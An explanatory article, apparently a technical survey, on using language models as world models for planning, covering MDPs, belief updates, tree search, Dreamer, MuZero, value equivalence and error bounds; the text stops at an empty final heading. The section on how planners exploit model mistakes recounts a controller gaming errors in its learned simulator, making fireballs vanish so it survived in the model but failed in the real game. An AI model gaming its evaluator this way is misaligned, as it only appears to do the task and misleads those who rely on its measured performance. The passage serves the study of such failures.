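# Large Language Models as World Models for Planning

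## The concepts behind planning with a model

In artificial intelligence, a world model takes the state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state, often together with a reward. An agent with a world model can compare several courses of action before it acts. The idea comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Reinforcement learning systems such as Dreamer and MuZero learn their world models from the transitions they observe in an environment. Large language models instead learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of it, and they already contain a good deal of general information about kitchens, online shops and computer terminals. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to use them as world models for environments that text can describe, but they disagree about the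 extent to which this general information can replace a model learned from the environment itself.

Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of putting a clean egg in the microwave. Agents are given similar chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household where they type commands and read short descriptions of the results. "Eggs are usually in the fridge" is knowledge about the environment, and it holds whatever the agent does next. "After I open the fridge I will see an egg" is a predicted transition, because it ties a result to an action. "Open the fridge" is a choice of action, the output of a policy. A language model can produce all three sentences with equal fluency, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one ability for evidence of another.

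### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its *state*, s, is the full condition of the environment, including where every object is, which doors are open, and whether the egg is clean. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do, such as "open microwave 1". The *transition function* T(s,a) gives the next state, s′. Where chance plays a part, T(s′ | s,a) gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) includes logs of agents attempting the egg task. In one transition, the agent is at a closed microwave, the command is "open microwave 1", and the reply is that the microwave is open. Nothing else in the kitchen changes, and a correct prediction of the next state has to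 reflect that too.

A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. In ALFWorld it is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, while WebShop, a simulated online shop, also gives partial scores. Under an all-or-nothing reward, picking up the egg scores 0 even though it is progress. *Value* measures this progress as the total future reward expected from a state, V(s), or from an action taken in that state, Q(s,a). A state in which the agent holds a clean egg has a high value before any reward has arrived. Most definitions also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Two wasted steps on the way to the fridge would similarly lower the value by about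 0.02.

A *policy* is the rule or model by which an agent chooses an action. It need not predict anything; it can learn "go to the fridge" by imitating successful runs. A *rollout* is a sequence of real or imagined steps from some starting state. Imagined steps require a transition function and a way to score the states they reach. Authors differ on whether the scoring belongs to the world model. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) includes both the transition dynamics and the reward function in it, whereas Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, use the term only for the transition function, T(s′ | s,a), and assign rewards to the agent. The distinction matters more when someone has to judge whether a half-finished job is going well than when the goal is as easy to check as an egg in a microwave.

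### What the agent cannot see

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the MDP as four functions, one of which maps an observation to a state. This mapping assumes that the *observation*, the part of the environment the agent gets to see, is enough to recover the full state, but in a kitchen it is not. *ARLArena* (2026) prints the first observation from an ALFWorld task in which the agent must put a cool egg in the microwave. The text lists 29 places, including thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a sink and a microwave, but does not mention an egg. The egg's location is part of the state but is missing from the observation. The same text could describe a kitchen with the egg in the fridge or one with the egg in cabinet 9, and the agent would need a different first move in each.

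This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Since the agent cannot choose its action from the state, it has to choose from its history of observations and actions, or from a *belief*, which gives a probability for each state the environment might be in. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes a belief update in which the agent first uses the transition function to predict how its action has changed things, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the prediction against what it observes. Suppose the agent is looking for an egg and starts with a probability of 0.6 that it is in the fridge, 0.3 that it is in the cabinets and 0.1 that it is anywhere else. The agent opens the fridge, sees all of its contents and finds no egg. Opening the fridge does not move the egg, so the prediction step leaves these probabilities unchanged.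 The correction step sets the fridge to zero and scales up the rest, to 0.75 for the cabinets and 0.25 for elsewhere. Computing exact updates and the best policy to go with them is in general "wildly intractable", as Murphy puts it. The agents of Qiao and colleagues use a simpler method and condition each action on the whole history as text.

Partial observation also complicates the second sentence about the egg. If h is the history and o′ the next observation, then for a single known environment Zhu's decomposition reduces to

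p(o′ | h,a) = Σ p(o′ | s′) · T(s′ | s,a) · p(s | h)

where the sum runs over the possible current states s and next states s′. From right to left, the factors are the belief about how things stand now, the transition, and the chance of seeing o′ once the new state has come about. With the belief above and a flawless transition function, the predicted chance of seeing an egg in the opened fridge is still only 0.6. An agent that announces an egg and finds none may therefore understand fridges perfectly well and be wrong about this household. Any test that scores predicted observations mixes those two errors unless the relevant part of the state is already in view.

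### Next-token prediction

A language model learns the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Hu and Shu compare this formula with T(s′ | s,a), which takes a state and an action as separate inputs. A language model takes only the preceding text, but one can write the state and action into that text and ask for the continuation. Zhu points out that if the training text is a log of alternating observations and actions, next-token prediction teaches the model both a policy, when the next token belongs to an action, and the environment's dynamics, when it belongs to an observation. If the log puts each observation before the action that led to it, the model learns to predict the observation without information about what the agent did.

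Most text is not a log of that kind. People usually mention that someone opened a fridge because something in it matters to the story, and they rarely record the fridges that held nothing of interest. A likely continuation therefore reflects many kitchens and many authors' habits. A planner needs the answer to a narrower question, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call "explicitly counterfactual": how would this state change if the agent took this action? The answers must cover actions that authors have little reason to describe, because agents do try them. Qiao and colleagues show an agent that closes a cabinet and then attempts to put a bar of soap in it. Zhu concludes that a model may predict plausible sequences without having learned accurate action-conditioned dynamics, especially for unfamiliar interventions and over long horizons. Language models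 may still have this ability, but it should not be assumed, and only measurement can show how much of it a given model has.

### Planning as search

With a transition function and a way to score states, planning becomes a search through a tree. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to the state the model predicts. A short plan for the egg has eight actions: go to the fridge, open it, take the egg, go to the sink, clean the egg, go to the microwave, open it, and put the egg in. If twenty actions were possible in every state, there would be about 26 billion sequences of that length, too many for a planner to try them all.

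A planner using *lookahead* predicts the results of candidate actions for one or a few steps, then picks the best action. Even a short lookahead can catch mistakes. In the logs from *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, an agent takes the egg out of the fridge and puts it straight back, then later repeats both actions. Two steps of accurate prediction would have shown that this returns the kitchen to its starting state. Planners also commonly carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result, and plan again from there, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating unchecked.

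*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows a deeper but uneven tree over many iterations, spending more of them on branches that look promising or have had few visits. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes each iteration in four phases.

The first step is *selection*, in which the algorithm starts at the root and walks down the tree it has built so far, choosing one action at each level, until it reaches a leaf, a state it has not yet explored beyond. In the kitchen, the leaf might be the state after "go to fridge" and "open fridge". In the next step, *expansion*, the planner proposes a few actions from the leaf, perhaps "take egg", "close fridge" and "go to sink", and the world model predicts the state each would produce. Those states become new nodes.

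The new nodes have no recorded rewards yet, so in the *simulation* phase the algorithm simulates what could follow from one of them. A quick policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two alternate until the rollout reaches the goal or some other stopping point. No action is taken in the real environment. *Back-propagation* then carries the rewards back up the path to the root, updating the estimate Q(s,a) for every action along the way and adding one to its visit count. For example, a rollout that ends with a clean egg in the microwave raises the estimate for "go to fridge", seven steps earlier.

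Selection needs a rule for trading off actions that have done well against actions with little evidence behind them. The usual one, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006 under the name UCT, picks the action with the highest score on

Q(s,a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of those visits in which the algorithm tried action a, and w sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the algorithm has visited a state ten times and w is 1. Action A has an estimated value of 0.6 from seven visits, and action B has 0.5 from three. A scores 0.6 + √(2.303/7), or about 1.17. B scores 0.5 + √(2.303/3), or about 1.38, so the algorithm tries B next even though A has the higher estimated value. If neither estimate changes, it also picks B in the following two iterations, then returns to A because B's exploration bonus has shrunk. If w were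 0.3 and the estimates stayed the same, the algorithm would try A once more before switching to B.

When the planner reaches its iteration limit, it chooses a path from the tree. It can follow the highest Q values down from the root, take the path to the most-visited leaf, or take the path from the iteration with the highest reward. Hao and colleagues found that the last option often worked best.

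When part of the state is hidden, the search tree also branches on what the agent might observe. "Open fridge" leads to one future with an egg in view and another without. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Lee, Hsu and Zhao, 2023) has the search sample between such futures according to a commonsense belief. Every value in the tree depends on predicted states. Hu and Shu note that in Go or chess the rules supply these states exactly. If a model of a kitchen is faulty, the search will find the plan that works best in the model, which may not work in the real kitchen.

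### What a language model can supply

A language model can enter this machinery at three points, and researchers have used the phrase "world model" for more than one of them.

A language model can supply knowledge for planning. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), an agent given a task involving an egg reasons that eggs are commonly stored in the fridge, then issues the command "go to fridge 1". It acts on this fact without first predicting a state. Planners that do predict states can also use such knowledge. *LLM-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) draws on common sense about where objects usually are, and which ones people keep together, to set the planner's initial belief.

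Alternatively, the language model can serve as T by supplying the transitions. Li and colleagues distinguish a language model that generates the next state as text from one that writes a program to compute it.

A language model can also propose actions, either as the whole policy or as a guide to search. Lee and colleagues multiply the exploration term in their selection rule by an estimate of how likely each action is to be the right one. The estimate comes from the language model's suggestions, so the search visits "open fridge" more often early on than "open window". One model can both propose actions and predict their effects. Hao and colleagues prompt the same language model first for candidate actions and then, with a different prompt, for the state that each action leads to.

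The labels in the literature do not follow these distinctions. Lee and colleagues prompt a language model for the likely positions of objects and call the result a commonsense world model, although it is a belief about the current state. Qiao and colleagues train a model to produce facts, workflows and summaries of progress. They call it a world *knowledge* model because it cannot yet work with a search algorithm such as MCTS to predict what will happen. Zhu's definition, a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, covers both. For planning, it is more useful to reserve "world model" for models that predict what will happen, because evidence for one role does not carry over to another. If an agent finishes the egg task more often after reading that eggs are usually in the fridge, the fact helped, but the result does not show whether the language model could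 have predicted what happens when the agent tries to put the egg into a closed microwave.

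## How world models are learned and used in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns what an action does, such as opening a microwave, by taking it. A learning algorithm then fits a model to many such experiences. In reinforcement learning, the model usually includes a reward predictor, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026). Researchers have worked on such models for more than three decades, and the models' successes and failures give a standard for judging language models in the same role.

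### From Dyna to training inside a model

Richard Sutton introduced an early design, Dyna, in 1990. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a loop that mixes real and hypothetical experience. After each real step, the agent updates its value estimates, its policy and a world model that copies the environment's one-step behavior. It then takes k hypothetical steps. For each one, it picks a state and an action, gets the next state and reward from the model, and updates its values and policy as it would after a real step.

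Sutton tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal. With k = 0, the agent learned only one more step of the route on each early trip, counting back from the goal. With k = 100, the hypothetical steps between real moves passed the value of the reward back through the maze, and the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. The main reason to learn a model is that the agent then needs less real experience.

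Dyna's model was a table with an entry for every state and action, which is impossible to build when the agent sees images. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the table with neural networks, reviving a design Schmidhuber had published in 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first system to make this kind of training work at scale on images. One network, V, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers called a latent code. A second network, M, has a memory and predicts the next code from the current code and the action. A very small controller, C, chooses the actions.

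In Ha and Schmidhuber's best-known experiment, the agent has to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps it survives, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, trained V and M on them, and had M also predict whether the agent would die. They then trained C, which had just 1,088 parameters, entirely inside M. C survived for about 900 steps there and about 1,100 in the real game. The real game was easier because they had made M's version more random to keep C from exploiting M's errors.

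### Dreamer: a policy trained on imagined rollouts

The Dreamer systems train V and M together as a single model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, present the third generation, DreamerV3. At time t the agent receives an input xₜ, such as an image, and the model computes:

- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoding of the current input: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
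- prediction of that encoding: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- predicted reward, end of episode and reconstructed input, each from hₜ and zₜ

The memory h summarizes the past, including the last action, and h and z together form the latent state. The encoder produces z using the new input, while the predictor estimates it as ẑ from h alone. Training reduces the difference between their probability distributions. Once the difference is small, the model can run forward without new inputs by using ẑ in place of z at each step.

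With this objective alone, an encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. DreamerV3 prevents this by requiring the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and by no longer training for predictability once the gap falls below a small threshold.

The policy, called the actor, learns from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a latent state computed from stored real experience and lasts 16 steps. At every step, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the next latent state and the reward. Another network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and training makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher return than the critic estimated. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without lookahead.

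Sixteen steps is a short span for tasks that take thousands. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which gives an *effective horizon* of 1/(1−γ), or about 333 steps. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, the first 16 steps would account for only about 5% of a state's value, and the critic would supply the rest. The world model therefore has to predict accurately over the short term, while the critic estimates the rewards that come later.

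With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized algorithms on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed curriculum, which requires finding a sequence of 12 items with very sparse rewards. All of its training runs collected diamonds, using one GPU each for nine days. But they needed up to 100 million steps, equal to about 100 days of play, while an experienced human takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The game was also simplified to make crafting and breaking blocks easier.

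*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft sessions without interacting with the game during training. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, first learns to predict video from past frames and actions. The researchers then train it further to predict the recorded players' actions and rewards on given tasks. Finally, they freeze the transformer and improve the policy on imagined rollouts that start from moments in the recordings.

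In 1,000 test episodes of one hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time, the first diamonds found by an agent trained only on recordings. Gemma 3, a model pretrained on general text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes after being fine-tuned to imitate the players in the same recordings. Imitation worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3, so in this case learning to predict the specific environment helped more than broad pretraining. Because Gemma 3 was used only as a policy, the comparison does not show how well it could have predicted transitions.

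The researchers also had a person play inside the model, attempting 16 tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. A video of someone building is likely to go on to show a large structure, but placing one block does not create one.

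Dreamer 4 needed little data about actions. The researchers trained versions of the model on all the video but gave them the matching mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, prediction accuracy improved 85% as much as it did with all 2,541 hours on one image-quality measure, and just as much on another. When the researchers supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still achieved 76% and 80% of the gain in two other regions of the game, which look very different. Its training included video of those regions without actions, and a version trained without that video did poorly there.

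### MuZero: search over a state with no required meaning

DreamerV3 has to be able to redraw what the agent sees. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, drops that requirement. It has three learned functions:

- representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

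The function h turns the observations so far into a latent state. From a latent state and a candidate action, g produces a reward and the next latent state. From any latent state, f produces a policy p and a value v. The superscript k counts hypothetical steps from the present.

MuZero runs MCTS over these latent states before every move, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. The policy p steers the search toward plausible actions. At each new leaf, the search uses the value v instead of playing out a rollout. MuZero then samples its real action in proportion to how often the search visited each one.

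To train the model, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the position at its start, and applies g five times with the actions that actually followed. At each step it compares three predictions with targets:

loss = Σₖ [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ]

The reward target is the observed reward. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the rewards over the next several steps plus a later value estimate. The policy target is the distribution of visits from the search, so the network gradually learns to reproduce the search's choices. The loss has no term for reconstructing the board or the screen, so the latent state for a chess position need not record where the bishops are unless that helps predict who wins and what to play.

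MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the exact rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the time allowed for search. In Go, MuZero performed as well as a search that used the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about 100 times the length of the searches in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest this may be because the learned model is less accurate in Atari.

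### Value equivalence

MuZero's success raises the question of what a model has to get right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer it with a definition that uses the Bellman operator, the basic update of value-based planning. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the operator is

(Bπ v)(s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s′) ]

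This is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with the action a drawn from π and the next state s′ from the model. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose an agent looking for an egg opens cabinet 9, which contains a plate, but the model predicts a mug. Neither object helps with finding the egg, so both resulting states have the same value, say 0.6. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the update is 0.594 for either state, so the error doesn't affect the plan. If the task changes to putting a mug in the microwave, the state with a mug might be worth 0.9 and the state with a plate 0.5. The update is then 0.891 under the model but should be 0.495, and the agent will open the wrong cabinet.

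Whether a model is value equivalent therefore depends on the tasks and policies it has to serve. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as more policies and value functions are considered, until only the true model is left. For an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, their bound allows up to 200 free dimensions in the transition function when the model must be equivalent for four independent policies and five independent value functions, and none when there are ten such value functions.

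They also show that if a model is too small to represent everything, the version that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size is. Ordinary training may use the model's capacity on common details that don't affect the decision. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticizes classical model learning for ignoring how the agent will use the model.

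DreamerV3, by contrast, relies more on image reconstruction than on reward and value prediction to learn its latent states. Performance fell much less when Hafner and colleagues stopped reward and value predictions from shaping those states than when they removed the reconstruction signal. This is likely because rewards can be sparse. In Minecraft, an agent that has never found a diamond gets almost no information from its rewards about what matters for finding one, but every frame carries information about how the world works. Predicting everything wastes capacity, but it doesn't require knowing the task in advance. When a language model is asked to simulate many environments for many tasks, the details that matter are similarly hard to know in advance, so we cannot assume its mistakes are harmless.

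### How prediction errors compound

When mistakes do matter, small ones can add up. A result known as the simulation lemma limits the damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

V is the true value of following a policy from state s, and V̂ is its value under the model. The model's expected reward is off by at most ε_R. The transition error ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, so ε_T/2 is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states.

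Error from the reward model grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and error from the transition model grows roughly with its square. The horizon is squared for transitions because the model can mispredict at every step, and each misprediction can affect all later rewards.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the danger at long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Their own bound accounts for the overlap that remains between the true and predicted futures:

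|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

The next table applies both bounds to a model that predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, also the largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

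A 1% model error distorts the value by less than a tenth of its maximum over a horizon of 10 steps, but can distort it by half over 100 steps. At DreamerV3's discount factor, the original lemma is useless because its error bound exceeds the maximum value, and even the tighter bound allows an error of 77% of that maximum.

Lobel and Parr give a simple example of the worst case. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a second state gives no reward and has no exit. In the true environment, an agent in the first state stays there forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance of moving to the second state at each step. With γ = 0.99, the first state's true value is 100 and the model's estimate is about 50. Many real errors are milder because the agent can recover from them.

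Authors disagree about how to read the lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that the loss grows with the square of the horizon, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the growth as linear and argues that this is generally the best one can hope for. Much of the difference comes from whether the loss is measured in absolute terms or as a fraction of the largest possible value. That maximum itself grows with the horizon, so a loss that grows with the square of the horizon in absolute terms grows only linearly as a fraction of the maximum.

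The 2024 note also suggests that the practical trouble comes less from errors accumulating than from the one-step error, because training may not make it small in the sense the theory requires. The lemma's error term, ε_T, ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If an environment is deterministic and a model confidently places a robot's arm one millimeter from its true position, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap, and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. The same happens when a predicted text description has one wrong word, even if the word doesn't matter.

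### How a planner exploits a model's mistakes

The simulation lemma applies to a fixed policy, but a planner compares many policies and picks the one that looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from doing so is at most twice the error bound for a single policy. That guarantee still requires the model's error to be small in every state, but a learned model is usually accurate only near its training data.

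Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value also favors overestimates. Suppose 20 plans are each truly worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.69 on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 0.82, because a wider search finds larger overestimates even though the model is equally accurate. More search can therefore lead to worse decisions when the model is faulty.

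In early experiments by Ha and Schmidhuber, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the controller learned to exploit errors in its world model, M. It found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller could also read M's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that steered M into error.

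They then varied the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness M adds when it samples the next state. At a temperature of 0.1, M was almost deterministic and its monsters never fired. The controller survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of an agent acting at random. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. At 1.3, the simulated game became so hard that survival in the real game fell to 753 steps. Added noise makes exploits unreliable, so the controller has to learn to dodge, but too much noise obscures how the game works.

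### Standard remedies

One way to limit the growth of model errors is to keep imagined rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start short rollouts from states the agent has visited and train the policy on the results, so errors can build up over only a few steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that such training often uses 5 to 20 imagined transitions for every real one, with the real ones helping to counteract the model's bias.

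A fixed rollout length is crude because a model may be reliable for fifty steps in one part of the environment and for two in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes estimating where the model is accurate enough and ending each rollout when it leaves that region.

An *ensemble* can help identify where a learned model is unreliable. It consists of several models trained on the same data from different starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) plans with such an ensemble, so a plan has to do well under several versions of the dynamics. On a simulated running task, this approach needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method without a model and 125 times fewer than another. However,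 comparing the models' predictions does not reveal a mistake that they all share.

Disagreement also shows where to gather more data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that first seeks out the states where its models' predictions differ most, then plans with the improved ensemble.

Continued data collection corrects many of a world model's errors. If the model predicts too good an outcome for some action, the planner will choose that action, the agent will observe the real outcome, and the new transition will be added to the training data. DreamerV3 trains its model, critic and actor together while the agent keeps acting, so this correction continues throughout training.

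Pessimistic errors in a model are harder to correct than optimistic ones, as Sutton showed by changing a maze after the agent had learned it. When he blocked the usual path and opened a longer one, a version of Dyna found the new route after about 800 steps, because following its outdated model led it into the barrier. When he instead opened a shortcut, the same version never found it, because the old path still worked as the model predicted. Only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut, but the bonus also led to some wasted moves while the maze stayed the same.

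Dreamer 4 cannot collect data during training, so it has to avoid situations that its recordings don't cover. It starts every rollout from a recorded moment and penalizes the policy for straying far from how the human players behaved. It also trains the dynamics without the half of the training mixture that the researchers had selected for success, because a model trained on too many successful attempts would predict success too readily.

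### Comparison with a prompted language model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a typical example of a language model in this role in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*. They prompt GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to simulate 31 text environments with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key. The prompt lists the objects, their properties, and the rules for the objects, actions and score. The model outputs the properties that change, the new score, and whether the game is over or won. It isn't trained on these environments but is given their rules, which MuZero has to learn from play. The table compares this approach with the two reinforcement learning designs.

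| | DreamerV3 | MuZero | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agent's own transitions in one environment | The agent's own play in one environment | General text, little of it in the form of transitions |
| Form of state | Latent code and memory, with enough detail to redraw the input | Latent state with no required meaning | Text, such as a list of objects and properties |
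| Action conditioning | Every training example includes the action | Every training example includes the action | Only through the wording of the prompt |
| Objective | Reconstruct inputs; predict the next latent state, reward and end of episode | Predict reward, value and policy | Predict the next token |
| Reward prediction | Trained output | Trained output | On request, from scoring rules or general knowledge |
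| Uncertainty | Probability distribution over next latent states | None in the transitions, which are deterministic | Token probabilities; one fixed answer at temperature 0 |
| Cost per step | One pass through a fairly small network | One pass through a small network | One pass through a large network for every token of the answer |
| Breadth | One environment per trained model | One game per trained model | Any environment that text can describe, with varying accuracy |

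Training the language model on transitions largely removes four of these differences. If each example contains a state, an action and the result, the training data is of the same kind as DreamerV3's, every prediction depends on an action, and next-token prediction teaches the transition function. The reward can be added as a few more tokens at the end of each example. Zhu notes that the same objective can also teach a model to infer which action caused a change in the environment, if the action is the part of the record it has to predict.

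Dreamer 4 suggests that such training might not need many transitions, since most of what it learned came from video without actions. But the analogy is limited because all of that video showed Minecraft, the only environment the model had to predict.

Training a language model on transitions reduces the difference in uncertainty but does not remove it. The model can learn that a drawer sticks one time in ten, but its token probabilities do not reliably show whether it was trained on enough similar drawers for that estimate to be trustworthy. DreamerV3 has the same weakness, which is why ensembles are useful. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where it always gives its most likely answer. A planner that uses such a model will never encounter an unlikely event, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller never encountered a fireball at low temperature.

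The remaining differences arise because the language model is large and works in text. A search with 50 simulations and a 100-token answer for each would take 5,000 passes through the model to choose one action, whereas MuZero ran 800 simulations in roughly a tenth of a second. A model that predicts text also lacks MuZero's freedom to leave details out. Standard training penalizes a wrong word about the plate in cabinet 9 just as it penalizes a wrong word about the egg, unless the designer chooses a state description that omits the plate.

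A language model used as a world model makes its predictions in text, which people can read, and the same model can be used in an environment it has never acted in. DreamerV3 and MuZero start each new environment with no knowledge of it. A language model can predict that a dropped egg will break before any agent has dropped one. Training DreamerV3 or MuZero on transitions from a single kitchen, however many, would not give them this advantage in the next kitchen.

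## Models that store commonsense about an environment

The World Knowledge Model (WKM) of Qiao and colleagues gives an agent advice, such as where to look for an egg and what to do with it next, instead of predictions. Their reason for not calling it a world model is roughly right, but it does not precisely distinguish the two kinds of model.

The world knowledge model (WKM) is meant to fix two failures of small language-model agents, and it supplies a different kind of knowledge for each. Early in a task, when an agent has seen little of the room, it tends to search blindly. Later, when it has a long history, it issues commands that the environment rejects.

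### How the World Knowledge Model works

*Task knowledge* is meant to reduce blind searching. Qiao and colleagues fine-tune a language model on expert runs and have the resulting agent attempt the training tasks. They prompt the model to compare the expert's run with the agent's and write down what would have helped, usually likely locations and a workflow. They treat the agent's run as the worse one even if it succeeded, because expert runs are often shorter and the comparison can still teach efficiency. Knowledge written from expert runs alone worked less well.

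In one of their training examples, the agent must examine a book under a desk lamp. According to the task knowledge, the agent should check every drawer and shelf, then check them again, and leave the garbage can and laundry hamper for last. In the accompanying run, the agent goes to the bed first and finds the book there. The advice is about bedrooms in general, so it may not fit a particular bedroom.

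*State knowledge* is a short summary of progress, for instance that the agent has picked up the book and still needs the lamp. The model writes one for every step of the expert runs. Qiao and colleagues store each one in a triplet of previous action, summary and next action.

They then train two models on the same backbone, each with its own small set of added weights. The agent model learns to act using the task knowledge in its prompt. The knowledge model learns to write task knowledge from the instruction and a summary from the history so far.

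When the agent faces a new task, the knowledge model writes the task knowledge once, at the start. At every step it also writes a fresh summary, which serves as a search query. Among the stored triplets with the same previous action, the system retrieves the 3,000 whose summaries are most similar. The share of those that continue with action a is p_know(a). The agent model supplies its own probability, p_agent(a), and the system picks the available action with the highest value of

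γ · p_agent(a) + (1 − γ) · p_know(a)

Suppose the agent is holding a clean egg and has just walked up to a closed microwave. The probabilities in this table are invented, but γ is 0.4, the value Qiao and colleagues used for ALFWorld.

| Action | p_agent | p_know | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| put egg 1 in microwave 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| open microwave 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| go to fridge 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

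On its own, the agent model would try to put the egg in the microwave while the door is closed. But in 2,100 of the 3,000 retrieved triplets, the expert opened the microwave next, which is enough to change the agent's choice. If γ were above about 0.71, the agent would still try to put the egg in. Qiao and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for WebShop and 0.7 for ScienceWorld, a text environment with school science experiments.

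This calculation counts what experts did in similar situations and does not represent what would happen if the agent tried the closed door. The agent's side of the formula is also rather crude, because p_agent comes from the first token of each command. Taken literally, this means it can distinguish "put" from "open" but not "go to fridge 1" from "go to sinkbasin 1".

### What the knowledge was worth

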